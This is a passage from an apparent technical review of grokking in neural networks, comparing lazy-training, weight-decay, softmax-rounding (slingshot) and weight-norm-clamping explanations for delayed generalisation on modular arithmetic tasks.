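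*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) tests this objection by varying learning rate and weight decay separately. It concludes that the rescaled sweep changes both, along with the size of the updates. With a fixed learning rate, α still affects grokking, but it does so by making the network's output probabilities more or less extreme. For that setting, the paper attributes the effect of α to these changes in optimisation and not to laziness as such. The transformer sweep is therefore not a surgical intervention, although the sweep on the polynomial task comes much closer to being one.

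Kumar and colleagues report that the transformer also departs from the linearised formula soon after training starts, and they attribute this to weight decay. They conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism for delayed feature learning. Their explanation of memorisation as lazy training is thus least secure for the transformer, the network for which researchers have the most detailed progress measures.

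They find further support in the effect of weight decay on timing. Earlier theory implies that weight decay changes the kernel at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay, so they expect the time to generalise to be inversely proportional to weight decay. Pracher and colleagues derived the same relationship from a different account, and Kataria's fitted formula has a weaker relationship. So even where the relationship holds, it can't establish that lazy training is the cause.

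*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), a more recent attempt to combine theories, linearises the network around its weights just after memorisation and calculates how much further they must turn before the network generalises. It describes this as compatible with the lazy-to-rich account, on the grounds that rich features have already formed by the time the network has memorised. But if the transition is over by then, it can't explain the delay that follows. Kumar and colleagues instead place feature learning after the early fit. Liu and colleagues' results support that order, since their embeddings had no visible structure when training accuracy first reached 100 per cent.

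### Weight decay as a way out of lazy training

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a common problem with progress measures derived from finished networks is that nobody understands well why the measures themselves improve. They try to derive the change from the training process. They study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, and train them from large initial weights with a small weight decay.

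Let s be the factor by which they enlarge the starting weights, and λ the strength of weight decay. They prove that at first the weights shrink roughly as

weights at time t ≈ s × e^(−λt) × (unscaled starting weights),

while their direction hardly changes. Large weights amplify the output, so a very small change of direction is enough to fit the training set. This is lazy training, even though the weight norm changes a lot. The amplification runs out when s × e^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, which happens at

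t ≈ (log s)/λ.

From then on, the network can fit its data only by changing direction substantially, which requires learning features. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for very large s, the network makes the same predictions as the starting kernel slightly before this time, and slightly after it approaches a solution that satisfies the basic mathematical conditions for the smallest norm. This change is sharp, taking up only a small share of the total training time. Their theorem addresses all three questions about the delay within one model, including why the network fits its training set first.

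To check the role of weight decay, they trained a two-layer network on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent. The network fitted the training set within a million steps, but its test accuracy jumped only at around ten million. At their settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 37 per cent of their size every five million steps, so the timing of the jump is about what weight decay would predict. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump.

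They also had a network complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. According to the theory, a network in the lazy phase should fill in zero for every missing entry except mirror images of known ones. The network fitted the known entries in about ten steps and recovered the rest after about a million. The formula gives roughly 230,000 steps, which is fairly close for a result that strictly holds only as s becomes very large.

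The formula does worse on Nanda and colleagues' main run, where weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 37 per cent of their size every 1,000 steps and test loss started to drop at about step 9,400. The formula would match that time only if s were around 10,000. The theorem does not cover AdamW, so the mismatch does not refute it, but we also cannot apply its explanation to that network unchanged.

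Lyu and colleagues predicted from their theory that a network should generalise early and get worse later if the starting kernel suits the task and the small-norm solution does not. They built a simple classification task that meets these conditions, and test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. They call this misgrokking. Unlike ungrokking, it involves no change to the training set. The result shows that the later phase of training improves test accuracy only when a small-norm solution suits the task.

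*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the slow phase more generally. Many settings of the weights can fit the training set perfectly, and together they form a surface. With a small weight decay λ, the network first moves quickly to this surface, almost as if there were no weight decay. At times of order 1/λ, it begins to drift along the surface towards a smaller norm while still fitting the training data. This result does not require large starting weights, so the fast phase need not be lazy. Musat's derivation for modular addition relies on the same kind of drift.

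In one example, a model had to reconstruct a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. Rank 3 means the matrix is a combination of three simple patterns. The model fitted the known entries by time 1, using many more patterns than it needed. From around time 100, all but three of them began to fade, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the original matrix.

Boursier and colleagues point out that this result concerns only optimisation and doesn't imply that test loss improves. For test loss to improve, solutions with a smaller norm must also generalise better, which is the circuit efficiency claim for modular addition. The two accounts are complementary here, since lazy training can explain why the network first fits its training data in a way that generalises badly, and efficiency can explain which way weight decay then moves it.

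### Disagreement about regression without weight decay

Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, a network can't grok when it minimises squared error without weight decay. But Kumar and colleagues report grokking under these conditions on their polynomial task and in their modulus-23 network.

The disagreement seems to be about how closely a network must fit its training set before the delay begins. Once squared error is exactly zero, the gradient is also zero and plain gradient descent stops. Any later improvement has to come from weight decay or some other influence. In the modulus-23 run, training accuracy was perfect but training loss was not yet zero, so the gradient could still change the features. That run counts as grokking if we measure the delay from perfect training accuracy, but not if training loss has to reach zero first.

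Classification with the usual loss is different because the loss never quite reaches zero. Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their modular-addition experiment and raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which let them follow the network over extremely long training times. It generalised, but only gradually, as training time went from 10^(10²) to 10^(10⁴). In their setting, weight decay makes the transition sharp and early enough to see in a practical run. This doesn't show that every network needs weight decay, since their training stayed close to the idealised limit of very small steps, and larger steps or noise might also help a network generalise sooner.

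### A slow feature that needs no weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model in which the source of the delay is easy to see. Every example has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label times a small number ε, so it always reveals the right answer, though faintly. The other d inputs are random nuisance features that say nothing about the label but can match it by chance in a finite training set. The model's output is

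f(x) = u × v × (core feature) + w · (nuisance features).

The nuisance weights w adjust quickly and soon account for most of the training labels. The core feature's contribution, θ = εuv, contains a product of two trained weights, like the circuit weights in Varma and colleagues' simulation with two lookup tables. It therefore grows slowly at first, then faster, then levels off.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pattern of growth is common to layered networks because the size of each layer's weights controls how fast the other layers learn. They add that training becomes lazy when one layer's weights are much larger than another's, or when the starting weights are large relative to the target. In both cases, the layers do little to amplify each other. Their account gives a reason for slow feature growth that the circuit-efficiency theory lacks, at least for features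 that are already weakly present.

Test accuracy in Gning and Dohmatob's model depends only on the ratio of θ to the size of the nuisance weights. When there are n training examples and clearly fewer nuisance features, the time to reach a given test accuracy is proportional to

1/(2ε(1 − d/n)).

Halving the strength of the core feature therefore doubles the delay. The delay also grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀, where θ₀ is the core feature's starting contribution. In the experiments with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in θ₀ should add about 1,150 units of training time when θ₀ is small. The measured times followed the predicted straight line.

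All of this happens without weight decay. Adding weight decay lengthens the delay in this model because it holds back the growth of the core feature. With the settings above, the model never reaches 95 per cent test accuracy once weight decay exceeds about 0.00017. But in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward until it became too strong for the network to fit its data. Two models can therefore produce the same training and test accuracy curves but respond in opposite ways to stronger weight decay.

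Test accuracy can lag for two reasons, even within this one model. With 360 nuisance features, the core feature has to grow to about 83 per cent of its full contribution before test accuracy reaches 95 per cent, and this growth takes up most of the delay. With 395 nuisance features, nearly as many as there are examples, the nuisance weights can still cause errors when the core feature is close to full strength. The formula for this case adds a delay proportional to the logarithm of 1/(1 − d/n) after the core feature has been largely learnt. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that similar learning curves can come from distinct mechanisms.

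They compare their fast and slow phases to the lazy-to-rich transition but do not equate the two. In their model, the input contains the useful feature from the start, whereas a modular-addition network receives arbitrary symbols and has to construct its waves. The model can explain why a weak but correct feature takes a long time to matter, but not how long a network needs to find one.

### Grokking without gradient descent

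Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, completely separated feature learning from fitting the training set. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs and has no internal features to train. Their procedure first fits the kernel machine exactly to the training set. It then calculates which input directions affect the predictions most, gives those directions more weight in the measure of similarity, and repeats both steps.

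On addition modulo 61, the training loss was zero at every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100 per cent. The experiment used no gradient descent or weight decay, so a late jump in test accuracy does not require either of them or a change in training loss.

The features changed gradually throughout. The table that the procedure uses to reweight the inputs became more and more circulant, meaning each row repeats the row above it, shifted one place along, as if the numbers stood in a circle. Mallinar and colleagues measured the departure from this pattern, which they call circulant deviation and use as a progress measure. It shrank almost steadily from the first round. Calculating it doesn't require the finished model, although they knew to look for the pattern only because they had examined finished models. They also prove that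 a kernel machine given suitable circulant features and the complete table for modular subtraction carries out a version of the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found.

In their most informative experiment, they supplied the structure in advance by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix. An ordinary kernel machine then generalised without any rounds of feature learning. A two-layer neural network given the same kind of inputs, and trained on 17.5 per cent of the possible examples, reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, with little delay. With the usual inputs, the network had not done so after 3,000 passes.

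This is better evidence than a progress curve, because changing the representation changed the delay. It supports the view that learning suitable features takes up much of the time before a network generalises, but it doesn't rule out a role for weight norm. In the same study, neural networks generalised poorly on some tasks without regularisation, but grokked with either weight decay or a penalty on how strongly the output responded to the input. Mallinar and colleagues expect the two penalties to act alike because both restrain the learned features. A kernel machine that fits its data exactly also has the smallest norm of all the functions that do so, under its current measure of similarity.

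The kernel experiment does not explain why a neural network memorises first. By design, each round fits the training set exactly before the features change. In a neural network, fitting and feature learning happen at the same time, and lazy training is one explanation of why fitting usually finishes first.

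## Experiments on the optimiser and number precision: slingshots

The circuit-efficiency account does not easily explain networks that grok without weight decay, such as the one in Power and colleagues' million-step run. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) looked for an explanation in the optimiser. They found recurring bursts of instability late in training, during which test accuracy tended to jump. Later experiments traced the bursts to rounding errors in calculating the loss, which gives them a much smaller role in explaining the delay.

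### The slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with Adam and no weight decay, a setup close to that of the million-step run. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

Once the network had fitted its training set, the weights of its last layer went through a repeating cycle, each round of which is called a slingshot. First, the norm of these weights grew quickly while the training loss stayed low and the features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong again, and the norm stopped growing. The features now changed rapidly, and validation accuracy often jumped. Later the norm started to grow again. In a follow-up test, Thilak and colleagues saw both slingshots and generalisation on all 18 arithmetic datasets.

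They suggest that the norm grows until the loss surface is so steeply curved that the optimiser overshoots and moves the weights abruptly. The curvature along the direction of the update did peak briefly each time the norm stopped growing. But the peak coincided with the loss spike, so it could be a cause or a result of the spike.

### Changing Adam's epsilon

Adam calculates the change to each weight roughly as

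step = learning rate × average gradient ÷ (√(average squared gradient) + ε),

where both averages cover recent steps. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the two averages nearly cancel and the step is about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient is. The constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. It matters only when gradients are about as small as ε, and they can become that small once the training loss is close to zero.

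Thilak and colleagues show that, for a bowl-shaped loss, a simplified version of this rule always converges if the curvature is below 2ε divided by the learning rate. They therefore expected slingshots to disappear at a large enough ε, and tried values up to 10⁻⁵. At smaller values, the network had more slingshots and grokked earlier. Every run that showed signs of grokking had slingshots. At 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates.

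This is better evidence than seeing spikes and jumps together in one run, because Thilak and colleagues changed a setting they expected to suppress slingshots, and grokking disappeared too. But ε also controls how fast the network learns from small gradients. If a gradient holds steady at 10⁻⁷, the step is 91 per cent of the learning rate with ε at 10⁻⁸, but only 1 per cent with ε at 10⁻⁵. The network with the largest ε may have failed to generalise because it had no slingshots, or because its weights had almost stopped changing. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that a large ε can stop learning by itself.

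In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) varied ε in a different network with weight decay on, and found that changing it still affected the time to generalise. For moderately difficult tasks the best value was about 10⁻⁴, ten times the value at which Thilak and colleagues' network failed. They attribute this to how sharply curved a solution the optimiser can settle in. So ε affects learning in ways that depend on the other settings, and switching slingshots on or off is at most one of them.

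A comparison of optimisers has a similar weakness. Thilak and colleagues trained the same transformer by gradient descent with momentum for 1.5 million steps, at three learning rates, and saw neither slingshots nor grokking. In gradient descent the step is proportional to the gradient, so it shrinks almost to zero as the training loss does. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network this way on modular addition, a growing share of the updates became too small to change the stored weights.

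### Grokking without slingshots

Some of the best evidence that grokking doesn't need slingshots comes from Thilak and colleagues themselves. With stronger weight decay, the slingshots and the delay both disappeared, and the network soon reached high validation accuracy. It isn't clear how stable these runs were, because Thilak and colleagues call them stable in the main text but report instability in the appendix. In a cleaner experiment, they limited the norm by rescaling the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length, without slingshots or weight decay. With a suitable setting, the network fitted its training set for modular division, trained stably and still generalised late. They conclude that controlling the norm may matter more than the slingshots.

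Nanda and colleagues saw strong slingshots in their two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer transformers grokked without any. Those one-layer networks had weight decay or another form of regularisation, so slingshots could still be necessary for grokking without regularisation. Kumar and colleagues' modulus-23 network is evidence against that, since it grokked with plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

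Nanda and colleagues could produce slingshots in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss with less precise numbers. They suggested that the slingshots occurred because many gradients were being rounded to zero, so Adam was combining gradients of very different sizes.

### How rounding can stop learning

The margin is a measure of how confident the network is in the right answer:

m = logit of the right answer − log(sum of e^logit over the wrong answers).

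The loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), which gets smaller as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)).

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but standard software calculates the left one. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so once m exceeds about 16.6, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the right answer become exactly zero. With 112 equally unlikely wrong answers, this happens when the right logit leads each of them by about 21. The gradients for the wrong answers remain, because calculating them doesn't involve subtracting 1. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. With 64-bit numbers, the threshold for m rises to about 36.7.

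A network that has memorised its training set moves towards this threshold because larger logits still lower its loss. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates pointed largely in the direction that enlarges the logits, especially in the output layer, where the cosine similarity between the updates and that direction reached 0.9.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without regularisation, and recorded the share of training examples in collapse. With larger training sets, test accuracy started to rise but stopped rising when collapse set in. Collapse came sooner with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. When the training set was 40 per cent of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy had improved, and the result looked like an ordinary failure to grok. In another run, they removed the gradients from the right answers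 from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was generalising. It stopped generalising, much as the collapsed networks had.

Prieto and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with x + 1 when x is zero or more, and with 1/(1 − x) when x is negative. With it, networks trained on 40 per cent of the table grokked without regularisation, while their weight norm rose substantially. However, StableMax also changes the loss so that its gradients shrink much more slowly as the network becomes confident. It could therefore speed up learning even in exact arithmetic.

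The second remedy removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, θ:

projected gradient = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ.

The network can then no longer lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

Generalisation is still delayed with StableMax, so rounding can't be the only cause of the delay, although it can prevent the network from ever generalising. The projection removes the delay, which is why Prieto and colleagues attribute it to the scaling of logits. But the projection also keeps the weight norm nearly constant when steps are small, and it stops the training loss and its gradients from shrinking so fast. Any of these changes might make the network generalise sooner.

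They attribute the delay under weight decay to the network first enlarging its logits, until the penalty for larger weights outweighs the gain, and only then following the more useful part of the gradient. This explanation fits Nanda and colleagues' main run poorly, because the weights there were already shrinking throughout circuit formation, which took up most of the delay. Weight growth can therefore account for only a small part of the delay in that run.

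### From rounding to loss spikes

Prieto and colleagues left open whether softmax collapse causes slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by training networks much as Thilak and colleagues had, but with 64-bit numbers. The spikes disappeared, even when only the loss calculation used the higher precision and the network stayed at 32 bits.

They also explain why the weights grow before a spike. In exact arithmetic, the logit gradients for an example add up to zero, so the total downward push on the wrong logits equals the upward push on the right one. After collapse, only the downward push remains. The last layer has one weight vector for each answer, and the average of these vectors drifts away from the average feature vector. That drift pushes the average feature vector further in the opposite direction, which strengthens the drift. Under simplifying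 assumptions, Liu, Cao and colleagues prove that both averages grow exponentially.

The growth is uneven across examples, and eventually some margins fall back below the threshold. The gradients for the right answers then suddenly return. By this time Adam's average of the squared gradients is tiny, so dividing by its square root produces a very large step. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimate that a gradient rising from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ should change each weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. At an actual spike, the changes clustered around plus and minus that value, compared with about 10⁻⁵ beforehand. However, the same formula would predict steps of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ before the spike, about twenty times larger than those observed, so the agreement is less exact than it looks.

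The interventions are more convincing than this estimate. Subtracting the average from the logit gradients, so that they add up to zero again, also eliminated the spikes. In another test, Liu, Cao and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent as soon as the training loss reached zero, and set the learning rate to 100,000 to imitate Adam's largest possible steps. A spike came at about the same time as with Adam, but the network never recovered. So Adam matters mainly because it allows such large steps and can shrink them afterwards.

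Softmax rounding may not be the only cause of slingshots. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, describes slingshots in small networks trained on sparse parity with hinge loss, which has no softmax. Hinge loss is exactly zero once an example is classified correctly by a fixed margin, so its gradients can also vanish and return abruptly. If this causes the slingshots, rounding is one way to expose a more general weakness of Adam.

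### Repairing the loss calculation

Removing the spikes doesn't by itself show whether they help a network generalise. On modular division, Liu, Cao and colleagues found that test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that the spikes move the network away from its current solution and let it resume learning from a different point.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, tested how repairing the loss calculation affects generalisation. Their version calculates the correct answer's gradient as minus the sum of the other answers' gradients, so it never rounds to zero at the threshold. Unlike StableMax, this leaves the loss mathematically unchanged, which makes it a much more targeted intervention.

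With weight decay, the spikes lowered test accuracy and delayed grokking. Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half the table for addition modulo 31. Across five seeds, test accuracy averaged 94 ± 5 per cent with the standard calculation and 100 per cent with the repaired one. Networks trained with the repaired calculation also grokked sooner on every seed.

A standard network and a repaired one were trained without weight decay to calculate a² + b² modulo 97. Both followed the same path to 61 per cent test accuracy. At around step 1,250, a single spike cut the standard network's accuracy to 23 per cent, while the repaired network went on to reach 85 per cent. The repaired network generalised well without weight decay or slingshots, but this was hardly a typical case of grokking, since test accuracy was already above 60 per cent so early.

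Barron and colleagues also compared several remedies on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent for three values of ε.

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Repaired, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Zero-sum gradients, 32-bit | 97.9 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
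| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 |

Liu, Cao and colleagues used the zero-sum method to eliminate spikes. It restores only a small fraction of the correct answer's missing gradient, and accuracy was below 50 per cent at the two smaller values of ε. The standard 32-bit networks, which still had spikes, did far better. So a spike may help a network when rounding has stalled its learning, even though the same network would do better with no rounding and no spikes. Prieto and colleagues had similarly suggested that slingshots lead to generalisation by preventing full collapse.

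Barron and colleagues propose another reason why spikes seem to help in Thilak and colleagues' networks. Those networks rescale their features before the output layer, so enlarging the earlier weights leaves the logits unchanged but makes each step smaller relative to the weights. Each spike enlarges the weights and so acts like a cut in the learning rate. This is plausible, but the two comparisons above don't test it because they used networks without such rescaling.

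The repaired calculation also helps explain the effect of ε. With weight decay, the margin settles at about log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual 10⁻⁸, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. At 10⁻⁷ it settles at about 16.1, and there are no spikes. Without weight decay, the margin keeps rising, but increasingly slowly once the gradients are smaller than ε. In Thilak and colleagues' run with ε at 10⁻⁵, this slowdown should begin at a margin of about 11.5. By the time the margin reached the threshold, the steps would be less than 1 per cent of their full size. A large ε therefore prevents slingshots by nearly halting training, so their sweep of ε can't separate the effect of preventing slingshots from that of nearly halting training.

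### What is left of slingshots as a cause

Slingshots are not necessary for grokking, and they slowed it down in Barron and colleagues' runs with weight decay. They come after memorisation, so they can't explain why the network memorises first. They also don't explain why the generalising circuit forms slowly in networks without slingshots.

Slingshots may still determine when the delay ends in runs that use Adam, 32-bit numbers, the standard loss and no regularisation. Power and colleagues' million-step run resembles the runs in which Thilak and colleagues and Liu, Cao and colleagues saw slingshots. Part of its delay, the most famous in the literature, could therefore be time when rounding had stalled learning until a spike restarted it. Repeating the run with the repaired loss would test this. If the network generalised much sooner, rounding would account for much of the delay. If it never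 generalised, the spikes would have been helping the network generalise in the original run.

### Restricted and excluded loss in a stalled run

Nanda and colleagues calculated excluded loss for a two-layer transformer that had slingshots during training. Excluded loss changed fairly smoothly before the network grokked, much as in their main one-layer run. The curve alone gives little reason to suspect a numerical error.

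The measures are also ambiguous when a network fails to grok. In Nanda and colleagues' typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, and they concluded that the generalising circuit hadn't formed. That may well be true, but excluded loss would look the same whether nothing favoured the circuit or the network had stopped learning, and restricted loss would stay flat in either case. Both measures describe what the network computes, so they don't show the rounding error in the gradient.

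Two simple checks on the loss calculation would have exposed the problem. One is to count the training examples whose loss is exactly zero, as Prieto and colleagues did, and the other is to test whether the logit gradients still add up to zero. Neither requires knowing the algorithm the network is learning or its key frequencies. The count also works as a warning sign, because test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began.

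In a result they call superficial, Prieto and colleagues found that a network trained with StableMax and no weight decay had output weights concentrated in a few frequencies, like the networks Nanda and colleagues studied. This result describes only the finished network. Tracking restricted and excluded loss throughout such a run would show whether circuit formation and cleanup still happen in that order while the weight norm is rising. If they do, weight decay cannot be driving cleanup in that run.

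### Is weight decay necessary?

A network that fails to grok without weight decay may have lost its gradients to rounding. In that case, the failure is little evidence about whether weight decay is needed to favour an efficient circuit. Weight decay also limits how large the logits grow, so runs with and without it differ in numerical stability as well as in the penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues used StableMax to train networks that grokked without weight decay, even on a training set where networks with the ordinary loss had made no progress, so weight decay isn't necessary in general.

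Rounding is unlikely to explain every failure, however. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues calculated their loss with 64-bit numbers, so their networks would not have reached the 32-bit threshold. Those networks may have slowed down because their gradients became smaller than ε, or they may really have needed regularisation. Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer, trained with squared error, failed to generalise without regularisation. Softmax collapse can't explain that failure, because squared error involves no softmax.

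Varma and colleagues' main evidence for circuit efficiency is less affected by this problem. Their networks ungrokked, losing the general solution, while weight decay was on. A rounding error that only stops learning would have left that solution in place.

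## Interventions during training: weight norm, representations and gradient directions

During a typical grokking run, the weight norm falls, the key frequencies gain strength and the network's internal activity becomes more orderly, all within the same few thousand steps. A plot can't show which of these changes drives the others. An experimenter can learn more by controlling one quantity during training and leaving the rest free, for example by holding the weight norm constant once the network has fitted its training set. If a falling norm ends the delay, the network should then never generalise. If the norm merely reflects other changes, the network should generalise at the usual time.

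How long the experimenter maintains an intervention also matters. Training can undo a single change to the weights, so if a one-off change has no effect on the delay, the change may not have lasted.

### Does grokking need a particular weight norm?

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued that networks generalise when their weight norm lies within a moderate range. On this view, a network with large starting weights memorises first, and the delay is the time weight decay takes to bring the norm down into that range. An experimenter can also bring the norm into that range by rescaling the starting weights.

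*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes several results that count against this. Golechha (2024) observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at weight norms outside the expected range, even without weight decay and while the norm was rising. Golechha concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but doesn't cause it. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with regularisation that favours sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew while the network generalised.

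So a network can grok without its norm falling, as Kumar and colleagues' modulus-23 network also did. But a rising norm doesn't show whether the network would have generalised sooner at a lower one. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, point out that even behind the usual correlation, causation could run in either direction. A smaller norm might help the network find the general solution, or finding that solution might let weight decay shrink the norm without harming accuracy, as the circuit-efficiency account holds.

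### Clamping the norm

Truong, Doan and colleagues tested the influence of the weight norm directly. They trained a small network, with embeddings and one hidden layer, on 40 per cent of the addition table for modulus 59. In ordinary training, the norm rose while the network memorised, then fell. The network reached 90 per cent test accuracy when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. That value hardly changed with the share of the table used for training, so it looked like a threshold.

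They then clamped the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6 by rescaling all the weights by a common factor after every step, starting from a point between memorisation and generalisation. Each clamped run had the same starting weights, training set and early history as its unclamped counterpart. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise over 16 seeds for each entry.

| Held norm as a multiple of 54.6 | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
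|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so 54.6 is not a threshold. The norm did have a large effect on timing, however. At a learning rate of 0.001, the times for multiples between 0.85 and 1.25 closely followed

steps to generalise ∝ e^(7.6 × multiple),

which means that raising the multiple by 0.1 roughly doubles the time. At 1.30 the time was about 30 per cent below what this formula predicts. Four moduli between 41 and 71 gave similar exponents. For modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 memorised but did not generalise in the time allowed, so a norm can also be too small.

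The results at 1.30 show that stopping training too early can easily mislead. At the lower learning rate, none of the 16 networks had generalised by step 20,000, and the group had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. But at least 12 had generalised by step 30,000.

When Truong, Doan and colleagues rescaled the weight norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times 54.6, and then let it change freely, the time to generalise stayed within about 15 per cent of normal. Starting with smaller weights did not make grokking happen earlier either, because the norm drifted back to its usual course. These results are evidence against the idea that networks only need to start with a weight norm in the right range.

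The row for 1.00 is the most informative about what happens during the delay. These networks spent most of their 4,077 steps at exactly the norm where unclamped networks generalise, and still didn't generalise until the end. Their total norm couldn't fall, so some other change must have taken up the time, and the norm affects how fast that change happens. The obvious candidate is the formation of the generalising circuit. In unclamped runs, the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm fell. But Truong, Doan and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits, and they describe this link as one of timing only.

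### What else the clamp changes

Clamping the norm also changes the size of the network's outputs, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the norm. This network multiplies its input by three weight matrices in turn, so raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 enlarges each matrix by about half and the outputs by a factor of roughly 3.6. Kumar and colleagues enlarged a network's outputs to make training lazier, and that also lengthened the delay. The clamp results therefore fit the lazy-to-rich account about as well as they fit an account based on the norm itself.

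These results are also compatible with circuit efficiency. When the norm is fixed, a network can enlarge its logits only by using its weights more efficiently, which still favours the more efficient circuit. A network held at a high norm already has large logits and a low training loss, so switching to that circuit reduces the loss less. This might also explain the exponential form, since the gradients shrink exponentially as the correct logit's lead grows. However, Adam largely compensates for small gradients, and Truong, Doan and colleagues don't derive the exponent. The results do count against accounts that require the total norm to fall.

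Truong, Doan and colleagues also argue that weaker regularisation could not have produced the long delays at norms above 54.6, because weight decay can only lower the norm. But they compared the clamped runs only with runs that used a weight decay of 1 or more. Elsewhere they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as in the runs clamped at 1.15 times 54.6. Weak weight decay can therefore reach at least part of the high-norm range, and clamping the norm there may have much the same effect.

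A larger norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights. Lyle and colleagues call this relative size the effective learning rate. For optimisers such as Adam,

effective learning rate = learning rate ÷ weight norm.

In a network whose output doesn't change when its weights are rescaled, the norm can affect training only through this ratio. Lyle and colleagues controlled the ratio by adding normalisation layers, which bring the network's internal activity to a standard size, and rescaling each layer's weights to their initial norm after every step. They could then set the effective learning rate by changing the ordinary learning rate. They trained a transformer like that of Varma and colleagues on 20 per cent of the addition table for modulus 117, and report that raising the effective learning rate can trigger grokking at any point in training. Because each layer's norm was fixed,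 a falling norm can't have been the trigger.

The effective learning rate doesn't explain the clamp results, though. A network held at 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.002 has an effective learning rate about 30 per cent higher than one held at 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001. It still took 23,168 steps to generalise, compared with 1,492 for the network held at 0.85.

Normalisation helps reconcile the two sets of experiments. Truong, Doan and colleagues clamped groups of weights in a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, where the size of most weights hardly affects the output. Holding any one group at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. When they removed the normalisation and clamped the total norm, the median time to grokking rose from 718 steps at 0.85 to 73,966 at 1.15. So the norm seems to act mainly through the size of the outputs in networks without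 normalisation, and more likely through the effective learning rate in networks with it.

### A delay law that the norm curve could satisfy by itself

A few months before the clamp study, members of the same group published *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, which treats the delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink the network from its memorising norm to its generalising norm. This is a more specific version of the slow drift towards smaller norms that Boursier and colleagues analysed. The law is

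delay ≈ (1/γ) × log(squared norm at memorisation ÷ squared norm after grokking),

where γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step. The group checked it in 293 runs, of which 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. They varied weight decay, learning rate, modulus and task, and let the norm follow.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems that the falling norm causes grokking. If the squared norm shrinks exponentially, this formula gives the time between any two points on its curve, whatever happens at those points. The second value is measured after the network has grokked, so the formula would fit fairly well even if something else caused the grokking while the norm kept falling.

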